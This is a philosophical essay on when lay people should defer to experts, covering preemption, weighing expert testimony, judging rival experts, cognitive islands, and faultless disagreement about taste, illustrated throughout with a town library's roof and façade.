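The engineer's judgement about the roof could easily meet all of these conditions, but an architect's praise for the front might well fail the last one.

Under this version, an expert's word replaces only reasons that belong to the expert's own field. A patient can therefore reject advice to take 4,000 pills on other grounds. For example, the patient may never have heard of anyone taking so many, which suggests that other physicians would disagree. People can also point out a contradiction in an expert's theory, or use physics to reject a forecast that it will rain potatoes. Grundmann considers eight outrageous claims and concludes that lay people can reject six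 of them in this way.

The other two are versions of the pills and the pastor set in isolated communities, where nobody can find out what other experts think. Grundmann accepts that it could be rational to believe the physician and the pastor there, though he allows that the danger of the pills might justify asking for more opinions first. In defence, he rightly says that rational beliefs are sometimes false. But it is still unattractive to say that believing the pastor could be rational for a woman who has lived among women all her life and has plenty of evidence against him.

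Jäger also argues that experts don't know everything. He retells a story by Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called the plan nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by a different route, and left without explaining. Bocheński did as he was told, but he couldn't tell whether the instructor had considered the reasons for his original plan.

Constantin and Grundmann do let lay people use their own judgement where their method is at least as good as the expert's. If an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible tonight, anyone can look up and check, so Constantin and Grundmann say the prediction falls outside the astronomer's area of authority. Jäger finds this odd, because the astronomer would lose authority even when people looked up and saw the comet. The oddity seems fairly mild, since the astronomer would still be an authority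 on where the comet will be next year. But it is simpler to say that seeing the comet is excellent evidence that counts alongside the prediction.

Grundmann's *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking* (2026) develops a theory of rationality meant to take experts' authority seriously while leaving room for lay people to scrutinise it.

### Experts as advisers

Lackey thinks people should always treat experts as advisers, whose word is evidence to weigh alongside other evidence. Her model is the expert witness in court. Jurors often hear experts from both sides and have to evaluate all the evidence. There would be little point in having jurors if an expert's word settled the matter.

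On this view, a good expert should be able to explain a judgement and answer questions about it. Lackey describes Matilda, an oncologist who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. Matilda hasn't seen the test results and knows the diagnosis only from a competent colleague. The diagnosis is correct, but Lackey thinks Matilda shouldn't state it flatly, because she couldn't answer the patient's questions.

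A complete novice may have nothing to weigh against an expert's judgement, as someone who asks a forensic scientist about gunshot residue probably has no evidence about it. Lackey replies that the novice may still have evidence about the scientist's reliability, and that an expert's word can be weighty enough to practically guarantee belief. So someone can treat an engineer as an adviser and still give the engineer's opinion about roofs far more weight than a shoemaker's.

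Nick Leonard (2025), in *Authoritative Testimony, Preemptive Reasons, and Opinionated Apprentices*, offers a new argument for weighing an expert's judgement with your other evidence. Fiona has a sore foot, and a test will show whether she has condition A or condition B. In one version, she hears only from Phyllis, an expert physician, who diagnoses A. In another, Irene, a talented intern who isn't yet an expert, examines the same results separately and also diagnoses A. Leonard thinks Fiona should be at least slightly more confident when both say A. But if Phyllis's word replaces all of Fiona's other evidence, Irene's opinion makes no difference.

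Defenders of preemption could say that an expert's judgement replaces only the evidence against it. Leonard answers with a version of the case in which Irene diagnoses B. Fiona should then be a little less confident in A, although Phyllis is still clearly the better judge. Suppose Phyllis is right 90% of the time and Irene 80%, their mistakes are independent, and A and B are equally likely beforehand. Fiona should be about 97% confident in A if both say A, and about 69% confident if Phyllis says A and Irene says B.

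This is a strong objection to Zagzebski's version. Grundmann might avoid it, because he lets lay people use information about what other people think, which includes Irene's diagnosis. But the more evidence he allows Fiona to keep, the closer he comes to Lackey's view.

### Deferring by degrees

Preemption looks more reasonable as the extreme case of a model that uses degrees of belief. Suppose the resident and the engineer have the same evidence. The resident could take a weighted average of their two opinions:

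$$\text{new belief} = w \times \text{engineer's belief} + (1-w) \times \text{resident's belief}$$

Here *w* is how confident the resident is that the engineer is the better judge of this question. Suppose the engineer is 0.95 confident that the roof will hold and the resident is 0.30 confident. The resident should move to about 0.89 if *w* is 0.90, and to about 0.94 if *w* is 0.99. Full preemption requires *w* to be 1. Hardly anyone should be that certain that the engineer is the better judge, but when the engineer is well qualified, weighing the two judgements gives almost the same result as full preemption.

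The averaging formula can never give a result higher than the more confident of the two opinions, so it can't capture how Irene's separate agreement should make Fiona more confident than Phyllis's opinion alone would. It also fails if the resident knows something the engineer doesn't. The resident should then try to believe what the engineer would believe after learning it, and the easiest way to find out is to tell the engineer.

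### What deference does to understanding

Jäger (2016), in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, argues that people go to authorities for understanding as well as for right answers. He describes understanding as grasping how the parts of a subject fit together, which involves seeing which reasons are good and how much each one matters. A teacher usually wants pupils to see where they went wrong and where they were right, rather than throw out their own reasons and memorise the answer. Jäger calls this kind of authority "Socratic".

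He adds that preemption can make people's beliefs less well supported, because a pupil who believes something for a good reason would have to stop relying on that reason as soon as the teacher agreed.

Grundmann replies that deference can come first and understanding later. Pupils can accept the expert's answer, then practise reasoning towards it without yet relying on their own reasoning. When they regularly reach the expert's answers by themselves, they have become experts and can trust their own judgement. This account fairly describes how students use the answers at the back of a textbook. It works less well for people who will never become experts but still want to understand why the roof has to slope. The loss of understanding also matters more on some subjects than others, and many philosophers think it matters a great deal in judging art.

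### Which view fits the roof

For ordinary technical questions, the view that experts are advisers seems best, provided people give the expert nearly all the weight. It explains why the resident should usually accept the engineer's answer, and why a second opinion or a glaring mistake should still matter. It can also accommodate Grundmann's best argument, because weighing evidence properly means not counting it twice. The engineer has already allowed for the roof being flat and thin, so the resident's impression that it looks flimsy should count for almost nothing.

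Letting an expert's judgement replace your own is still a useful habit, because people who try to weigh the two may give their own far too much weight, as the Monty Hall puzzle suggests. A resident with no training would do better not to redo the load calculation.

But the resident might know that the wind off the school next door piles snow against that side of the site every January, which the drawings don't show. The resident should tell the engineer. If the engineer takes the drifts into account and still says the roof will hold, the resident should believe the engineer.

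## How can an outsider tell which experts deserve trust?

It is harder to know whether to believe an expert when another expert disagrees. Suppose the town's engineer says the library roof will hold, but the county's engineer studies the same drawings and says it will fail in a heavy winter. The residents can't do the calculation themselves, so they have to judge the engineers. Goldman calls this the novice/2-expert problem and lists five kinds of evidence that might help: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records.

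### What outsiders can learn about rival experts

The residents could start by listening to the engineers argue. They will hear many statements that Goldman calls "esoteric", which only people in the field can assess, such as how a steel joint behaves under load. Outsiders can check the statements he calls "exoteric". Since experts' arguments rely heavily on esoteric premises, a novice can rarely follow them to the conclusion, but can still notice how the debate goes. If the county's engineer answers every objection and the town's engineer answers none, the best explanation may be that the county's engineer knows more. Goldman gives less weight to quick, smooth answers, because a well-coached witness can produce those too.

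Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, is more pessimistic. He focuses on experts whose interests differ from their listeners', such as salespeople and politicians. A good coach would train such an expert to reply confidently to every objection, even without a real answer, and the audience couldn't tell the difference. Levy expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled debaters.

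The residents could also ask other engineers, but agreement adds evidence only if the people who agree are at least partly independent, as Goldman's example of the guru showed. Levy adds that outsiders can't easily tell how much independence is enough, because good researchers have to rely on each other, as Hardwig's 99 physicists did. Critics of a scientific consensus can call this reliance groupthink, and only someone who knows the field can tell whether they are right.

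For Goldman, degrees and licences are a form of agreement too, because the people who award them have judged that the candidate knows the field's basic methods and facts. Credentials are easy to look up, but Guerrero points out that people can fake or inflate them. In some professions, nearly everyone, or everyone who pays, gets an excellent rating, and some industries have created their own "peer-reviewed" journals. A genuine credential may also be in the wrong field. Goldman himself cites a book in which Robyn Dawes argues that the expertise of the mental health professions is doubtful despite their credentials.

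If only one of the engineers owns shares in the steel company, the residents have a reason to prefer the other. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have chosen to study their most promising drugs, which would explain part of the gap, but the gap is still a good reason to check who paid for a study.

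Knowing about experts' interests helps less when every expert has something to gain. Customers already know, for example, that mechanics make money from repairs. A bias that a whole field shares is even harder to deal with, because a second opinion wouldn't reveal it.

Guerrero suggests that an expert's interests can sometimes be brought closer to everyone else's. He recalls a story about the officials responsible for preparing China Southern Airlines' computers for the year 2000, who were on an airplane as that year began. Passengers could take some comfort from that without understanding the software. But this approach works only if outsiders can tell when the expert has failed.

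### How an expert's claim becomes checkable

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. But to use a track record, novices must know whether the expert's past answers were right, and people who knew that would seem to be experts already.

Goldman's solution is that a claim only experts can assess at one time may be one that anyone can check later. In 2000, few people could work out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130, but anyone standing in the street there that day will be able to tell. A driver may not know which part of a dead car to replace, but can tell that the car started after the mechanic replaced one. If someone keeps making claims that outsiders can't yet assess, and keeps turning out to be right, outsiders can infer that this person has special knowledge without having it themselves.

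An expert's correct answer is less likely to be luck when there were many possible answers. A doctor who finds a medicine that works has chosen it from tens of thousands. Many patients would have recovered anyway, so Goldman says the novice should check whether the doctor's patients recover faster than untreated ones. Once novices have identified a few experts in this way, they can cautiously trust people those experts have trained or recommended.

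However, a track record has to be long enough to separate good experts from mediocre ones. Suppose a good engineer is right 90% of the time and a mediocre one 70%. The good engineer has a 73% chance of being right three times in a row, and the mediocre one has a 34% chance, so three successes only about double the odds that a given engineer is the good one. Twenty successes in a row would multiply those odds by about 150.

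Short track records can mislead a whole community. Huang found this in *Track Records*, using a computer simulation in which scientists estimate how often a biased coin lands heads. They all toss the coin, see how well everyone else has predicted past tosses, and partly adopt the opinions of the best predictors. The records are complete and correct, but the group still ends up less accurate than one whose members rely only on their own tosses. Some scientists do well early by luck, and others adopt their mistakes. Opinions then become so similar that later results barely separate good scientists from bad ones. Accuracy improves greatly when the scientists wait for 50 tosses before listening to anyone.

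Even a long record of successful work may not show that all of it was necessary. Levy notes that if your new brake pads work well, the mechanic is probably competent at fitting them, but this is not good evidence that the old ones needed replacing. Likewise, a roof that has survived thirty winters was strong enough, but it might have been just as safe with less steel.

Guerrero would also check an expert's record for dishonesty, such as faking data, misrepresenting opponents, or repeating refuted claims without answering the refutations.

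### Which fields produce accurate experts?

Before comparing two experts, an outsider might ask whether anyone in their field is accurate. In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) argued that two groups of psychologists had drawn different conclusions about experts because they had studied different fields. Those who studied decision-making had looked mainly at fields concerned with human behaviour, such as clinical psychology, while those who studied thinking had concentrated on fields such as physics, where the subject matter doesn't keep changing.

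Shanteau also listed features of tasks that experts tend to do well. The table applies some of them to two questions about the library.

| Experts tend to do better when | Will the roof carry the snow? | Is the front good architecture? |
|---|---|---|
| The problem is fairly predictable | Yes | Unclear |
| The task repeats | Yes, with variations | Partly, since sites and purposes differ |
| Feedback is available | Yes, largely from load tests, since few roofs fail | Yes, but largely from critics and other architects |
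| Objective analysis is possible | Yes | For some parts, such as daylight |
| The decision is about things, not behaviour | Yes | Partly, since people's responses may matter |

A field doesn't need every feature on Shanteau's list. He thought experts did better with things that stay the same, and the weather keeps changing, but Feldon reports in *Expertise* that Shanteau found expert weather forecasters almost perfectly consistent. This may be because forecasters make the same kinds of prediction every day and soon find out whether it rained. Consistent judgments can still be inaccurate, though, as they would be if a critic condemned every concrete building, including the good ones.

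Larrick and Feiler argue in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience makes people experts only if it gives them immediate, accurate feedback, which it can do only if the task is predictable. They base the point about predictability partly on a 2009 article by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein.

Chess meets both conditions, because the rules never change and a bad move often loses a piece within minutes. Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate that chess masters can immediately recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces, which lets them find a good move without working through every possibility. Strong players need about ten years of serious play to learn that many. A commentator who predicts the effects of a treaty might wait ten years to find out whether the prediction was right, and the next treaty could be quite different.

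Architects learn from leaks and heating bills what went wrong with a building, fairly accurately but slowly. Praise and prizes may come sooner, but they come largely from critics and other architects, so architects might mainly learn from experience to predict what those people will admire. This would make them good judges of buildings only if those people are good judges too, which outsiders may have no way to check.

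### What is a cognitive island?

In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls a field a "cognitive island" if only experts can tell who its experts are.

One consideration is whether outsiders can recognise success in the field. Nguyen calls a field "obvious" if the average adult can. For example, anyone can test a supposed expert axe-thrower by providing an axe and pointing at a target. Aeronautical engineering is obvious too, even though most people couldn't evaluate a single engineer's work, because anyone can see that planes rarely crash. This gives outsiders a reason to trust the field as a whole, including the licences it gives its members.

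In a "subtle" field, outsiders have no such test. Nguyen says he can't distinguish a good proof in number theory from mechanically generated garbage. He also repeats the common remark that unsophisticated viewers can't tell great abstract expressionist paintings from a child's, although in experiments lay people have done somewhat better than guessing.

An outsider can also ask whether a field with a public test relies on the expert's field. Particle physics is subtle, but nuclear engineers depend on it, and everyone can see whether a reactor works. Nguyen would call particle physics "linked" and a field without any such connection "isolated". A field that is both subtle and isolated is a cognitive island.

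Nguyen thinks aesthetics and morality are among the most likely "cognitive islands", fields in which it takes expertise to recognize an expert. People who don't understand free jazz can't hear when it is brilliant, so they can easily dismiss the whole genre as a fraud. He also asks what field outside aesthetics depends on a jazz critic's judgements. He doesn't try to prove that aesthetics is an island, and he allows that isolation comes in degrees. He suggests the term "cognitive swamp" for a field such as high-end finance, which outsiders can check in principle but only with great difficulty in practice.

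### Three problems for people on an island

Nguyen takes the "credentials problem" from Michael Cholbi, who was writing about moral advice. Cholbi argued that only experts can recognise experts, and that experts don't need advice. If both claims are true, nobody who needs advice can find a good adviser.

Nguyen replies that most people who want advice are somewhere between expert and complete beginner. He has plenty of musical training, but he still asks other musicians which albums to buy and who the best voice teacher in town is. Some of the reviewers he trusts can quickly hear qualities in an album that he needs hundreds of listens to discover.

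A partial expert can also test an adviser on subjects they already know, then trust the adviser slightly beyond them. For example, someone who knows brick houses well could check an architect's opinions about those before relying on the architect about a concrete one. This assumes that good judgement about brick houses carries over to concrete ones, which is plausible but not certain. The test doesn't help a complete novice, as Nguyen admits. This limitation matters more for music than for morality, because plenty of people think they know nothing about music, while hardly anyone thinks they know nothing about right and wrong.

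Partial experts seem to judge advisers by how often the advisers agree with them. This creates the "agreement problem", because if every disagreement counts against the adviser, partial experts could never identify an adviser better than themselves. Nguyen thinks this problem can be solved too. In one of his examples, he believes he has seen everything in an artwork until his friend Xiu points out details he missed. Once he notices them, they change how he understands the work. If Xiu does this regularly, he has good reason to think she is more perceptive than he is.

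Nguyen considers only the "public licence" problem insurmountable. A public licence is a generally accepted way of evaluating experts that can settle disputes. Sarah McGrath had pointed out that morality has nothing like an eye exam to show whose moral vision is good. On an island, people may find good advisers but be unable to prove that those advisers are good to anyone who sees things differently.

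Suppose half the town loves columns and the other half prefers plain glass. Each half will tend to trust architects who share its taste, so neither can settle the argument about the library by telling the other to listen to the experts. Even if both halves agreed on which architects were good, they would probably rank them differently, as Nguyen expects libertarians and progressives to rank economists differently. An architect's licence may reassure both halves that the building will be safe, but it won't persuade them about the columns.

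### How bad taste leads to bad advisers

Xiu can help only because Nguyen can recognise a relevant detail when she points to it. A bad critic also points things out, and someone with poor judgement may be just as impressed. Nguyen calls the possible result a "runaway personal echo chamber". People risk this when they use their own judgement to choose the experts they rely on to check it, and have no other way to discover a mistake.

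Comparing experts on more cases can make an outsider more likely to trust the wrong one. Suppose there is a fact about which albums are good, and two critics disagree about 25 of them, with the better critic right every time. A listener judges each album separately and then trusts the critic who agreed with them more often. A listener with a 60% chance of being right about each album has an 85% chance of choosing the better critic, but one with only a 40% chance of being right has an 85% chance of choosing the worse critic. Comparing the critics on 101 albums would raise both 85% figures to about 98%.

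Neither listener is lazy or dishonest. Nguyen contrasts a personal echo chamber like theirs with the one that Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella described around Rush Limbaugh and Fox News. Jamieson and Cappella said that Limbaugh and Fox had tried to alienate their audience from other sources, but a personal echo chamber needs no such manipulation. Nguyen's examples are mostly moral, such as someone who admires pick-up artists and learns from them to lie and manipulate people. In music, a guitarist who thinks speed is everything might choose the fastest teacher in town and become even more certain of it.

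An outsider might listen to everybody instead of choosing whom to trust. Bert Baumgaertner tried this in computer models, but it worked only if confident people were more likely to be right. Otherwise, it spread whichever beliefs were most deeply entrenched. Huang found a modest improvement when half of the scientists in her model chose whom to listen to at random, though the model isn't about critics. Nguyen concludes that if there are true cognitive islands, runaway echo chambers on them are "inevitable and inescapable".

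Nguyen's conclusion seems too pessimistic about most people's taste. Someone who is wrong about most jazz might still be a good judge of singing, and could start by looking for an adviser who is good on singers. Nguyen's solution to the credentials problem allows for this. His conclusion fits people whose judgement is bad throughout a field, and there may not be many of them.

### Are design, cooking and music really so isolated?

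Outsiders can test a designer in many ways. They can see that a chair wobbles, or that people keep pushing a door they are supposed to pull. Diners can tell when the chicken is raw or the food has made them ill. Many untrained listeners notice when a singer misses a note, and they can test a musician's ear by playing notes on a piano and asking the musician to name them. In a story David Hume tells, two wine tasters are ridiculed until a key found at the bottom of the cask proves them right.

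These tests cover only part of what people want from an expert on taste, since a sturdy chair can be ugly and a singer can be in tune but dull. They are therefore more useful for ruling out bad experts than for identifying good ones. Someone who can't hear that a note is flat is unlikely to be a good judge of singing, but a person with bad taste may hear it too.

Nguyen's question about the jazz critic has better answers in other arts. Film directors rely on composers, and anyone in the cinema can see whether the audience jumps. A composer who reliably frightens audiences knows something about how music affects people. Similarly, restaurant owners can count how many customers come back, and a chef who keeps the restaurant full knows something about what people like to eat. An outsider who only wants a pleasant dinner can choose a chef this way even if, as Nguyen could reply, popular food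 isn't always good food.

Outsiders can also become partial experts more easily in these fields than in number theory. Anyone curious about free jazz can spend a winter listening to it with a knowledgeable friend's help. If they come to love it, they may have learned to hear qualities the music always had, or they may just have picked up the friend's taste, and it could be hard for them to tell which.

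Design and cooking seem much less isolated than free jazz, because other people can check the results of much of what designers and cooks do. Within music, a wedding band is easier to evaluate than an experimental composer. But in all these fields, the judgement that a work is *good*, apart from how well it functions or how many people like it, still looks isolated, and Nguyen's view is most convincing about that judgement.

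### Can novices solve the problem at all?

Levy doubts that Goldman's evidence works as intended even in science. He agrees that people use it, but he thinks it only lets them extend trust they already have. People who trust major universities and newspapers also trust the scientists those institutions endorse. Climate sceptics do the same with other institutions, and they too can point to impressive credentials and accuse their opponents of bias.

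Levy compares novices who try to settle such disputes to experts who make confident judgements outside their own fields, which philosophers call "epistemic trespassing". He thinks, for example, that it takes expertise to see why the tobacco industry's research funding was corrupting in a way that government grants are not. The industry paid for a great deal of research, some of it into real but very rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking.

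If Levy is right, people can become trapped among bad advisers even in fields where public tests exist. He also explains well why track records seem more useful in philosophers' examples than in public controversies. When outsiders can easily check a record, they usually have already, and the dispute doesn't last. But in many everyday choices, a particular person hasn't checked yet and would benefit from doing so. Levy accepts that track records help in such cases, as when a homeowner choosing a roofer looks at the roofer's earlier work. His criticism is strongest for long-running disputes in which one side is trying to confuse the public.

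In *Non experts*, Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023) object that philosophers following Goldman have studied the experts and treated novices as competent, unbiased and all alike. They draw on Hugo Mercier's research, which suggests that people judge messages by criteria like those on Goldman's list, such as a speaker's past performance. But some people can't follow the argument, and others distrust the speaker for political reasons.

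This creates a problem for honest experts. During the COVID-19 pandemic, telling everyone to wear a mask everywhere suited people who would struggle with detailed advice, but it could alienate those who saw no point in wearing one on a walk alone. Experts who gave each group a different message risked looking inconsistent. Similarly, the town's engineer can either tell residents that the roof is safe or explain the remaining uncertainty.

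Levy thinks there is little useful advice to give novices, and that it would be better to make reliable experts easier to recognise. He points out that buyers and sellers once relied on personal reputation, which trade associations and other institutions partly replaced as societies became larger and more anonymous. He wants similar institutions for knowledge, though he worries about giving governments or companies too much power over it.

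A town could pay for an independent structural check of every public building and publish the results. It could also ask the people who use each architect's earlier buildings what they think of them after five years. Residents would still have to trust whoever did the checking.

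## Where does technical competence end and taste begin?

If an independent check confirms that the library's roof is sound, residents who doubted it should change their minds. If two residents disagree about whether the front is beautiful, it is harder to imagine a check that would settle the argument, and perhaps neither is mistaken. Philosophers call a disagreement in which neither side is mistaken a "faultless disagreement". If this is one, an expert would be wrong to tell either resident that they are mistaken.

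### Can two people disagree without either being wrong?

In *Alethic Pluralism, Deflationism, and Faultless Disagreement* (2021), Crispin Wright imagines two diners who agree to leave a 12 percent tip but come up with different amounts. At least one of them must have made a mistake, perhaps by pressing the wrong key on a phone. If they also disagree about whether the sardines were tasty, most people wouldn't assume that either had made a mistake, or that they should keep investigating until they agreed.

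In *Faultless Disagreement* (2004), Max Kölbel defines a faultless disagreement as one where one person believes a claim, another believes its opposite, and neither has made a mistake. In his example, Olivia thinks Matisse is better than Picasso and Felicity thinks Picasso is better. Both know the paintings well and have thought about them carefully, and each seems to have exactly the view she ought to have. Kölbel doesn't think every disagreement about taste is like this. Someone who says that Grace Kelly was prettier than the actress Mai Zetterling may have forgotten what Zetterling looked like, and could correct his mistake by looking at a photograph.

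A short argument seems to show that faultless disagreement is impossible. If Matisse is better, Felicity believes something untrue, and if he isn't, Olivia does. Believing something untrue is a mistake, so one of them has made a mistake. The same reasoning applies to the sardines and to any other disagreement. Philosophers respond to this argument in four main ways, which have different implications for deference.

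### What four theories of taste imply for deference

Realists accept the argument and think that either Olivia or Felicity is wrong, even if nobody can ever find out which. Kölbel objects that this doesn't explain why people treat a disagreement about sardines so differently from one about how many people are in a room. A milder realist can reply that both women formed their beliefs responsibly, although one of the beliefs is false. Hu (2020) defends a view of this kind in *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement*. Kölbel finds it puzzling that someone could know all the relevant facts, reason flawlessly, and still be wrong about whether an actress is pretty. His objection is convincing for sardines, since it is hard to say what the diner who disliked them has missed, but it is weaker for paintings, where even a careful viewer can overlook a great deal.

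For a realist about beauty, deferring to a critic works much like deferring to a roofer about a roof. If some critics are right more often than other people, their verdicts are evidence of what is beautiful.

Contextualists say that Olivia and Felicity don't really disagree. On the simplest version of this view, "Matisse is better" means "I prefer Matisse", so both women can be right, just as one person can truthfully say "I am hungry" while another truthfully says "I am not". A critic who praises Picasso is then reporting a preference, which gives Olivia no reason to change her mind. But Kölbel mentions another version, in which "Matisse is better" means that the experts recognised in the speaker's society rate Matisse higher. If Olivia meant that, asking those experts would be about the best way to check her claim.

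Kölbel argues that contextualists misdescribe what people believe. Suppose that on Monday he believes Matisse is better, and also believes that he prefers Matisse. He spends Tuesday looking at paintings and changes his mind by Wednesday. He will now say that his first belief was false, because Matisse isn't better, but that his second was true, because he did prefer Matisse on Monday. He couldn't say this if the two beliefs were the same.

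Expressivists think that "Matisse is better" expresses a feeling or attitude. In A. J. Ayer's version, the sentence is neither true nor false, so a critic has no knowledge of Matisse's merit to pass on. Someone could still copy the critic's attitude, but that would be more like joining in applause than believing an engineer. Later expressivists, such as Simon Blackburn, allow judgements of value to contradict each other. Kölbel replies that the argument against faultless disagreement can then be restated without the word "true", since these expressivists would surely accept that it is a mistake to judge sardines tasty if they aren't. If they do accept this, they can also say that some critics make fewer mistakes than others, and deference makes more sense.

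Kölbel, a relativist, thinks Olivia and Felicity disagree about a single claim whose truth depends on a person's perspective. He compares this to claims whose truth depends on the time. "The library is open" can be true at noon and false at midnight without changing its meaning. On this view, it is a mistake to believe something untrue *from your own perspective*, and neither woman has done that.

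He supports this with an observation about how children learn to talk. A teacher who hates chocolate ice cream will let a child call it delicious, but won't let the child say there are 20 chairs in a room with 25. But if the child calls the ice cream delicious and never wants to eat it, the teacher will suspect that the child hasn't learned the word.

### Experts who share or know your standard

Relativists seem to have trouble explaining why anyone should listen to a critic, since a verdict that is true for the critic may be false for the listener. Simion and Kelp, in *Aesthetic Disagreement, Aesthetic Testimony, and Defeat*, illustrate this objection with Mary, who loves avant-garde fashion and has bought a felt hat decorated with velvet aubergines. Her traditionalist friend Ann calls it ugly, and Mary reasonably ignores her. But if all of Mary's avant-garde friends called it ugly, or a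 panel of fashion experts unanimously did, she should become less confident that it is pretty. Simion and Kelp argue that neither contextualists nor relativists can explain this, because the hat's being ugly by other people's standards doesn't make it any less likely to be pretty by hers. They think realists can explain it easily.

The objection overlooks that people can be wrong about their own standards. Mary may love the hat in the shop and find it silly by the end of the week. Suppose she is 80% confident that she will still find it pretty after a good look. Her friends call ugly 70% of the hats she ends up disliking, but only 20% of the hats she goes on liking. If they call this one ugly, her confidence should fall to about 53%. Ann calls 95% of avant-garde hats ugly, whether or not Mary goes on liking them, so Ann's opinion should leave Mary's confidence at 80%. Both figures measure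 Mary's confidence that the hat is pretty by her own standard, so a relativist can accept them.

Simion and Kelp reply that Mary should lose confidence after hearing from the experts even if she doesn't know that their standards resemble hers. But she probably assumes some resemblance, as most people do. If she knew that their standards had nothing in common with hers, it would be much less obvious that she should care about their poll.

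An adviser doesn't have to share your standard, as long as they know it. A wine merchant who can't stand sweet wine may have learned from a customer's past orders which sweet wines that customer will enjoy. Realists and relativists could both recommend this merchant. They would disagree about a merchant who says the customer *ought* to prefer dry wine. If realism is true, that claim could be expert knowledge, but a relativist would ask whose standard the merchant has in mind.

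### Why measurements can't prove that a vase is delicate

In *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959), Frank Sibley argues that we can't avoid this dispute by reducing beauty to things that experts can measure. He distinguishes two kinds of remark about a work of art. Anyone with normal eyes, ears and intelligence can notice that a painting uses pale blues and has kneeling figures in the foreground, but it takes perceptiveness to notice that the painting is serene or lacks balance. He uses "aesthetic" for terms of the second kind, such as "serene", "balanced", "graceful" and "garish".

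Aesthetic qualities depend on non-aesthetic features. A vase is delicate because of its pale colours and gentle curves, and would stop being delicate if they changed enough. Yet Sibley claims that no list of non-aesthetic features guarantees that a vase is delicate. Someone could accept that it is pale pink, slightly curved and lightly mottled, and still wonder whether it is delicate. He contrasts this with intelligence. Being good at chess counts only in favour of somebody's intelligence, and if you add enough abilities like it, nobody can sensibly deny that the person is intelligent.

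Very different aesthetic qualities can depend on almost the same features. Paleness, slimness and lightness are typical of delicate things, but also of insipid ones. A feature can also help one work and harm another. A regular metre makes one poem powerful and another monotonous, and a pale colour that makes one picture delicate may spoil the delicacy of another. Research on what people like hasn't produced a formula for what makes a picture or poem good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetics and Cognitive Science* (2022), people across cultures tend to like saturated blue, but its presence isn't in general a reason to admire a picture, since muddy brown may be the right colour in another context.

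Sibley accepts that a description can rule out some qualities. If a painting consists only of a few very pale blue and grey bars on a pale fawn background, it can't be gaudy. He also accepts a few exceptions, such as glassware, where thinner often means more delicate. But he thinks someone who relied on rules like this would only be guessing. They might often say the right thing about statuettes and poems, but would have no more reason to choose tasteful objects for themselves than a deaf person has to avoid noisy places.

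An architect could measure every window in the library's front and still be unable to prove that the front is graceful. Whether it is graceful is also a separate question from whether people like it, since a resident could see that it is graceful and still prefer something heavier. Sibley uses "taste" to mean an ability to notice things, and he sets aside questions about personal preference. If he is right, some people may be better than others at seeing gracefulness, even though they can't prove it with measurements.

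But they can help other people see it. Sibley says that critics support their judgements by pointing out features, including ones that anybody can notice. A critic might tell a resident to look at how the windows narrow towards the roof. If the resident then sees that the front is graceful, they no longer need to take the critic's word for it.

### How do people draw the line themselves?

Philosophers have often followed Kant in thinking that people ordinarily treat judgements of beauty as correct or incorrect for everyone. *De Pulchritudine non est Disputandum* (Cova, Olivola and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 2,392 people in 19 countries. Each person described something they found very beautiful, then imagined meeting someone who didn't find it beautiful at all. Only 7% said one of them would be correct and the other not. Another 41% said both would be correct, and 52% said neither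 would be, because it makes no sense to talk about correctness here.

The first answer, that only one person could be right, was the least popular in every region, ranging from about 5% in Europe to 22% in South and Southeast Asia. More educated people were less likely to choose it. Regions differed more over the other two answers. In East Asia, 54% said both people would be correct, while in South America 69% said it made no sense to talk about correctness. Professional philosophers seem to be unusual, since 41% of them called aesthetic value objective in a separate survey.

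Contesi, Terrone and colleagues reply in *The Problem of Taste to the Experimental Test* that philosophers were mostly interested in how people behave. People say there is no disputing about taste, and then they argue about films, defer to experts and dismiss some opinions as absurd. Contesi and colleagues compare this to the behavior of people who sincerely reject racism but pass over job applicants with "black-sounding" names. They also point out that asking what people "find" beautiful encourages a subjective answer, and that more people chose the first answer in later experiments with improved wording.

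This is a fair criticism, but deferring to experts is weak evidence that people are secretly realists about taste. Someone who thinks both sides in a disagreement can be correct might follow a critic because the critic's taste resembles their own. *Receiving advice on matters of taste* reports four studies in which people chose music from recommendations and found advisers who behaved similarly to them very appealing.

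Shoppers face a practical version of this question when they decide whether one product is objectively better than another or just suits them better. Spiller and Belogolova (2017), in *On Consumer Beliefs about Quality and Taste*, found that people disagree about this even when comparing the same two products. An earlier draft, *Discrepant Beliefs About Quality and Taste* (2015), describes three studies of 200 people each, in which each person compared leading brands in four of 16 categories, such as beer, cars and parcel delivery. People called the difference a matter of quality about as often as a matter of taste. For a typical pair, more than a third of those with an opinion disagreed with the majority about which it was. People who saw one pair as a matter of quality also tended to see the others that way, so the answers depend partly on the person.

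People who thought their choice was objectively better were willing to pay more for it and referred to themselves less when explaining it. In a study of olive oil, even people who had chosen the lower-quality oil said they would pay more for the better one. This suggests that people can distinguish what they prefer from what they think is good.

These beliefs may also affect whose advice people take. UCLA Anderson Review's *Examining the Difference Between Quality and Taste in Consumer Preferences* suggests that when experts and other consumers choose differently, people may be more likely to follow the experts on quality and the consumers on taste. This is plausible, but the published paper mainly reports what people pay, say and infer. It mentions letting others decide only as something its findings could help explain.

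Spiller and Belogolova also found that people who saw others make contradictory choices became more likely to call the difference a matter of taste. This inference is understandable but can be wrong. Two engineers may disagree about a roof because one of them has made a mistake. People may also agree on a matter of taste, as when a whole town shares an opinion of a building's front because the residents grew up among similar buildings.

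### How to split a mixed question

A better approach is to look at what the answer depends on. This takes three steps:

1. Split the question into parts that different kinds of evidence would answer.
2. Ask whether the answer to each part would change if somebody else asked it, and if so, why.
3. If a part contains a word such as "should", "best" or "enough", state the aim that it assumes.

In the second step, it matters why the answers differ. The answer to "Can I read that sign from here?" varies from person to person only because eyesight varies, so an optician could answer it. The answer to "Will I enjoy reading in that room?" varies because people enjoy different things, which makes it a matter of taste.

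The table applies the method to the five claims about the library.

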